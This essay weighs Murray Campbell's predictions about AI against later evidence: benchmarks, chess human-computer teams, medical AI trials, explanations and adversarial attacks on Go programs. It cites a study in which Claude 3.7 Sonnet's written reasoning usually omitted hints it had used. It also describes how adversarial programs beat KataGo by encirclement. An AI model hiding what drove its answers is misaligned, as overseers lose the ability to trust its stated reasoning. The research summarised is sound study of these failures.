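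The scores rose fast. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026) and 100% (ARC Prize's *Results*).

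The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse previous work. Human players remember the whole game, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people. Still, the 30-point gap shows how much the model's performance depends on the software around it.

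The March scores may also have understated what models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026), another test built from games with undisclosed rules, presents its games as text. It rewrites the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of characters, because a model that fails on a grid may be able to reason about the pattern but have trouble seeing it.

These results contradict Campbell's 2022 claim, but only for the strongest models. Without retraining, a single model can now handle unfamiliar rules that would have forced Deep Blue's team to redesign their system. Smaller models often fail at this. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for instance, scored 89% on the first ARC benchmark, which has no interactive games, but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. The games are still closed worlds with a few possible actions and a definite way to win, so the results are little help in judging Campbell's other point, that most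 real problems are not like that.

### Gaps that would last for decades

IBM's post for the 2017 anniversary predicted that AI's gaps in common sense and in creative and strategic thinking would "likely remain for decades to come". Campbell was more cautious when he spoke for himself that year. He told IDG News Service that "real multi-step reasoning and planning and strategic thinking" were not currently a great strength of deep learning. That was accurate in 2017, and he did not predict how long it would remain true.

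Multi-step reasoning is now the easiest of these to test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Nine years earlier, IBM had estimated that reasoning of this kind would take "decades".

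But mathematics has a lot in common with chess. A problem states everything the solver may assume, the rules of inference don't change, and a proof is either valid or not. This result therefore does little to undermine Campbell's distinction between closed problems and messy ones. His estimate that there are "very few" closed problems looks weaker, since it leaves out most of mathematics. Common sense is harder to judge, because neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath tests whether a model can notice, for example, that a patient's story doesn't make sense.

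Campbell also thought in 2016 that AI safety questions were worth studying but would not become really important for decades. In 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

Campbell saw no reason in principle why people could not build AGI. He expected advances towards it within ten years of 2022, but forecast that it was still decades away. That forecast may apply only to superintelligence, because AI Business did not clearly distinguish AGI from superintelligence when it paraphrased him.

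Read literally, "decades" from 2022 means 2042 or later. Current forecasts differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert. These forecasts cover somewhat different things, but Campbell was off by only a few years if Erdil's median is right, and by more than a decade if Patel is right.

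### Neuro-symbolic AI and the proof checkers

Campbell's remedy for the gaps was neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Neural networks can learn patterns that nobody could write down, but they may give confident wrong answers. People have to supply the rules of a symbolic program, but they can check its steps. Campbell hoped to get "the strength of the neural approach plus the strength of the symbolic approach".

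Campbell grew less definite over time about the need to combine machine learning with something like machine reasoning. In 2019 he told Lyle that machine learning alone would not lead to broader AI and that the combination would be "essential". By 2022 he described it as a hope. In Prague in 2024 he said, in Krutský's paraphrase, that AI programs still lacked some critical ingredients that were "possibly symbolic".

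IBM has taken the same position as Campbell. eeNews Europe reports that Arvind Krishna, the company's chief executive, sees a zero to one percent chance that approaches centred on language models will ever deliver AGI, and that he expects any route to it to add explicit knowledge. Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's site, cites a survey in which most AI researchers thought deep learning alone would not be enough. The opposing view also has distinguished supporters, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, which argues for hybrids, quotes him as saying in 2020, "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything."

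Francesca Rossi, a colleague of Campbell's at IBM, gave Brodsky an example of a hybrid in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. AI systems for mathematics now often work this way. A neural model writes a proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. AlphaProof learned by using Lean to check which of its attempts had succeeded. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

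On one reading, this is just what Campbell recommended. The network supplies ideas and the symbolic program supplies certainty, which also makes the results safe to train on. AlphaZero and today's Stockfish are precedents in chess, since both combine a learned evaluation with an explicit search.

On the other reading, Lean only checks proofs. It cannot choose a promising approach or invent a useful intermediate result, which are the parts of mathematics that require reasoning. A year after AlphaProof, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Rossi herself described the change in a conversation with Campbell. According to IBM Research's *How close are we to real AI reasoning?*, people programmed reasoning into AI in the early days, but that code has since given way to abilities that emerge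 from training. Campbell was asking the questions, so we can't tell from the conversation whether he agreed.

The ARC-AGI-3 results only partly fit either reading. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Explicit symbols evidently helped, as Campbell expected, but a trained network produced them without a separately built reasoning program. The second reading is therefore stronger if his remedy meant that engineers had to add the symbolic part by hand, which is how most people would have understood "combining" in 2019. His case for outside checking holds up better. A direct test would run the same model on the same problems with and without a checker, both in training and in use, and measure how much worse it performs without one.

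## Campbell on people working with machines

The lesson Campbell most often drew from Deep Blue was about people and computers working together. He told Scientific American in 2017 that people play chess by intuition and pattern recognition while computers search, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. He told IDG News Service that combining them had soon produced a player "better than either a human alone or a computer alone". He thought this was "still true" twenty years later, and that it applied to practically every real-world problem. But by 2022 he was saying that people could hardly improve on the computer at chess.

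### When people stopped helping chess engines

Friedel recalled in ChessBase that after the 1997 match he and Kasparov discussed what to do about machines that would soon be stronger than any player. One of Kasparov's ideas was Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. He tried it in 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but that the León match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation. Both men had a computer, so the match could not show whether a player with a computer was stronger than a computer alone.

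Freestyle tournaments, open to people, programs or any mix of the two, gave better evidence. In a 2005 event, Hydra, a chess supercomputer like Deep Blue, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at getting the computers to analyze the right positions very deeply, and concluded that a good way of working with computers could matter more than chess strength.

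The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later checked the moves from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a 2013 version of Stockfish to compare 850 freestyle performances with 849 by unaided computers. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse when he measured the size of the errors. The computers probably benefited from playing many of their games at a slower pace.

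By 2014 human-computer teams had only a small advantage over engines playing alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that in a tournament he was directing, the teams had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. They scored 55.7% of the points, an edge of about 40 Elo points. The two-standard-error range is −4 to +85, which just includes zero, so the result could be due to chance. The teams also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and weighting the two colours equally reduces their edge to about 31 points. One private engine, running on unusually powerful hardware, won four games against the teams, lost four and drew 22, so a powerful enough computer could already make up for whatever the person added.

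The next large test took place in April and May 2017, around the time of Campbell's 2017 interviews. An engine called Zor finished first, and the best human-computer team came third. Ozymandias, a participant, recalculated the ratings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* to allow for disconnections and mouse slips, and put Zor at 2600 and the leading team at 2589 after 20 games each. An 11-point gap over so few games doesn't show that either was stronger, but Campbell's claim required the teams to be ahead.

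Kasparov still agreed with Campbell that spring. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), he was asked whether a person with several programs was better than the strongest single program. He answered, "There's no doubt about it," provided the operator was good enough. A month later, in *We don't need to lose out to machines*, he told O'Neill (2017) that machines would "inevitably outstrip even human-plus-machine" at nearly any discrete task, including chess. The first remark may have been about the present and the second about the future.

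People went on helping for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move. In The Washington Times (2016), the new world champion, Leonardo Ljubičić, attributed success to feeding the computer more good ideas than the opponent did. Even so, 87% of the games in his final were draws. Edwards, who won a later title, described an earlier game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). The engines of the day rated castling and staying a pawn ahead highest, though the resulting ending was a draw. He found a rook move that led to a winning ending too far ahead for them to calculate. He wrote that engines with neural networks had since removed most such chances.

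The final that Edwards won ended in 2022 with one ordinary win in 120 games, excluding forfeits and a clerical error, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). For the next final, Uski's *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. Wins appeared only after one of the finalists died. Ten players eventually shared the title.

Every finalist has a strong engine, and a better player may be unable to win if correct play leads to a draw, so these draws don't prove that people add nothing. But Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and still drew it. Campbell's "still true" was probably out of date for chess at tournament speed when he said it, though it held for a few more years in correspondence chess.

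### Four phases

Campbell's later account allows for this change. He described his four phases in Austin in 2022, as Yao reported, and again in Prague in 2024, according to *The Evolving Role of Games in AI*. He put chess in the fourth phase but gave no dates for the other phases. The examples in the table match the phases only approximately.

| Phase | The computer | What an expert adds | Example from chess |
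|---|---|---|---|
| First | Too weak to help | Nearly everything | Kasparov beats 32 chess computers 32–0 in 1985 |
| Second | Very good at certain things, but weaker overall | Judgment and the final decision | Advanced Chess in León, 1998 |
| Third | Better overall, with gaps | Corrections where the gaps are | Freestyle teams, about 2005 to 2014 |
| Fourth | Better in every respect | Almost nothing | Engines since about 2017, later in correspondence chess |

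In this scheme, a team beats both of its members only in the second and third phases. The 2017 lesson therefore applies only to a stage in a field's development and cannot hold permanently for "practically every" problem. Campbell had hinted at a limit in 2017, when he told IDG News Service that he expected people and machines to work together this way over the next decade. In Prague he advised his audience to choose careers where collaboration would last as long as possible. The write-up concludes that collaboration has an "expiration date", after which AI will drive people out of their fields, but the wording is its author's and Campbell may not have put it so starkly.

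Computers are also still useful to chess players in the fourth phase. Children can now practise at home against an opponent stronger than any trainer, which Kasparov thought had helped produce younger grandmasters. Campbell worried more about activities people do because they must. He said in Prague that people would keep playing chess for fun, but that writing, which is often a chore and also develops the mind, was in danger.

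Campbell almost certainly meant to put software engineering in the second phase, although Yao reported that he put it in the first. His example in 2022 was Copilot, a tool that suggested short pieces of code.

Software has advanced a great deal since then. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

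The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted only tasks that people chose to hand over. Together they suggest that software is late in the second phase, with some kinds of work already in the third. Google's 88% could stay high even after AI becomes the better programmer, because somebody has to decide what software is for, and a person who steers a change may be doing that. Campbell's phases leave out this decision because he took them from chess, where the rules define winning.

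### The evidence from medicine

Campbell's usual example of partnership was a doctor advised by an AI system. He told IDG News Service that IBM had built a system that classified photographs of skin lesions, often more accurately than human experts. It might report an 85 percent chance of cancer and recommend a biopsy, but a doctor who knew the patient's history could have good reason to disagree. Campbell also hoped that sensors in old people's homes would alert carers to unusual behaviour, and that he would benefit from them himself in retirement.

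To test whether a person and a machine perform better together than either does alone, an experiment has to measure each separately and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments, from medicine and many other fields, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the combination did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23.

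The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. People who are worse than the machine at a task have trouble telling which of its answers to reject. These results fit Campbell's later scheme much better than his 2017 claim, though the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and did not all use trained professionals.

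*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) tested the case Campbell had described. Doctors with good AI advice were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone, and the least experienced doctors gained the most. But faulty advice misled even the experts, so the doctor's judgment was a weaker safeguard than Campbell had suggested.

Language models have made the comparison less favourable to doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Campbell had told Scientific American that computers should not take over diagnosis because it involves intangibles that are hard to capture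 in data. The experiment left out most of these, because somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record in each written case.

The best evidence from real patients is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

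This is a strong argument for giving radiologists AI, but it supports only half of Campbell's claim. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so it is unclear whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgment or made it slightly worse.

Watson, the product behind many of Campbell's medical examples, did badly. Forbes reported in February 2017, a few months before the anniversary, that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent $62 million on a Watson cancer adviser before shelving it. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm. These problems don't refute the idea of partnership, which depends on the machine giving good advice. But one of Watson's best-known customers had already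 given up on it when Campbell was describing what such a system could do for doctors.

### Explanations and the final word

Campbell told New in 2016 that people had to understand an AI adviser's reasoning before trusting it, or they would not know when to overrule it. He also said that people should have the final word on serious decisions "for many decades to come", though not on film or book recommendations.

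Deep Blue would have failed the first condition. In 1996 an IBM publicist suggested that the team explain some of its moves to Scientific American, and Campbell replied that this was hard because each came from a search of about 20 billion moves. The machine printed only the line of play it rated highest. In 2017 he still said that anyone given a Deep Blue recommendation would have to do a lot of work to find the reason for it. Deep Blue's code was written by hand and the machine was still hard to understand, so the problem isn't unique to neural networks.

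Campbell outlined two remedies to IDG News Service. In the first, people take many of a system's decisions and work out an understandable reason for each, which is laborious. A second system then learns from these pairs to explain new decisions. The other remedy is to use a model made of rules from the start, such as a rule that people will be uncomfortable if the temperature and humidity exceed certain values. He admitted that simple rules could not handle some real problems, and said researchers were looking for explanations that were "true but also useful".

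The first remedy is more likely to produce useful explanations than true ones. The second system learns what people accept as a good reason, which may have nothing to do with how the first system reached its decision. Modern language models have a similar weakness, even though they can write out their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not find that explanations significantly improved the performance of human-AI teams. Campbell was right that people need to know when to overrule a machine, but explanations have so far given them little help in deciding.

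His second condition is hard to reconcile with his fourth phase, in which the expert can neither improve the computer's decisions nor understand them. Someone with the final say over such a system could only approve its decisions or, on average, make them worse. There can still be good reasons to keep a person in charge. Campbell's reason was partly responsibility. He said a recommendation is a tool, and a human decision-maker has to answer for using it. When the interviewer asked whether a court could rely on a machine's explanation, he said the question was probably beyond his knowledge.

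Kasparov also expects people to remain involved. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he predicted that experts, including doctors, would become operators, like pilots with an autopilot, and that people would supply the last few per cent of accuracy. In Austin he said that the human role was shrinking but would never disappear. His most recent remarks are more about misuse. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, printed excerpts from a Washington Post interview in which Kasparov said the danger comes from "bad actors" and called the machine an amplifier of both good and bad. If he is right, keeping a person in charge does not prevent misuse by that person.

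### Gaps that people see and machines miss

Campbell had another reason for keeping people involved. He said in Austin that however good AI became, it would have gaps that it could not recognize itself but that people could see from "experience and world knowledge." He cited a new paper in which a very simple system had defeated a highly proficient Go program.

Yao did not name the paper, but it was almost certainly *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, which appeared on 1 November 2022, three days before her report. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could easily beat their program, but it won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at close to superhuman strength.

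That first attack was less impressive than it sounds. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game and gave the attacker the win under the computer scoring rules in use. Most human players would have said KataGo was winning. In 2023 the researchers published a more serious attack. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a group of stones, then encircles the surrounding stones, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

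KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence along with repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

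So Campbell was right that a program far stronger than any person can have a gap that an amateur can exploit. His explanation of how people find such gaps fits this case less well. A second program found the gap by playing against KataGo. Go players had not noticed it from experience, but people understood it once they had seen the games.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests for the kind of gap that Campbell had in mind. Google researchers wrote its 544 questions to be easy for people, starting from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

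Because the researchers started from known failures, the exam probably makes such gaps look more common than they are in ordinary use. Most of the remaining gaps have little to do with world knowledge, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. But the drop from about 97% to 86% matters for the doctor in Campbell's example. Users will find it hard to know when to step in if an adviser is nearly always right but then gets a slightly different version of the same easy question wrong.
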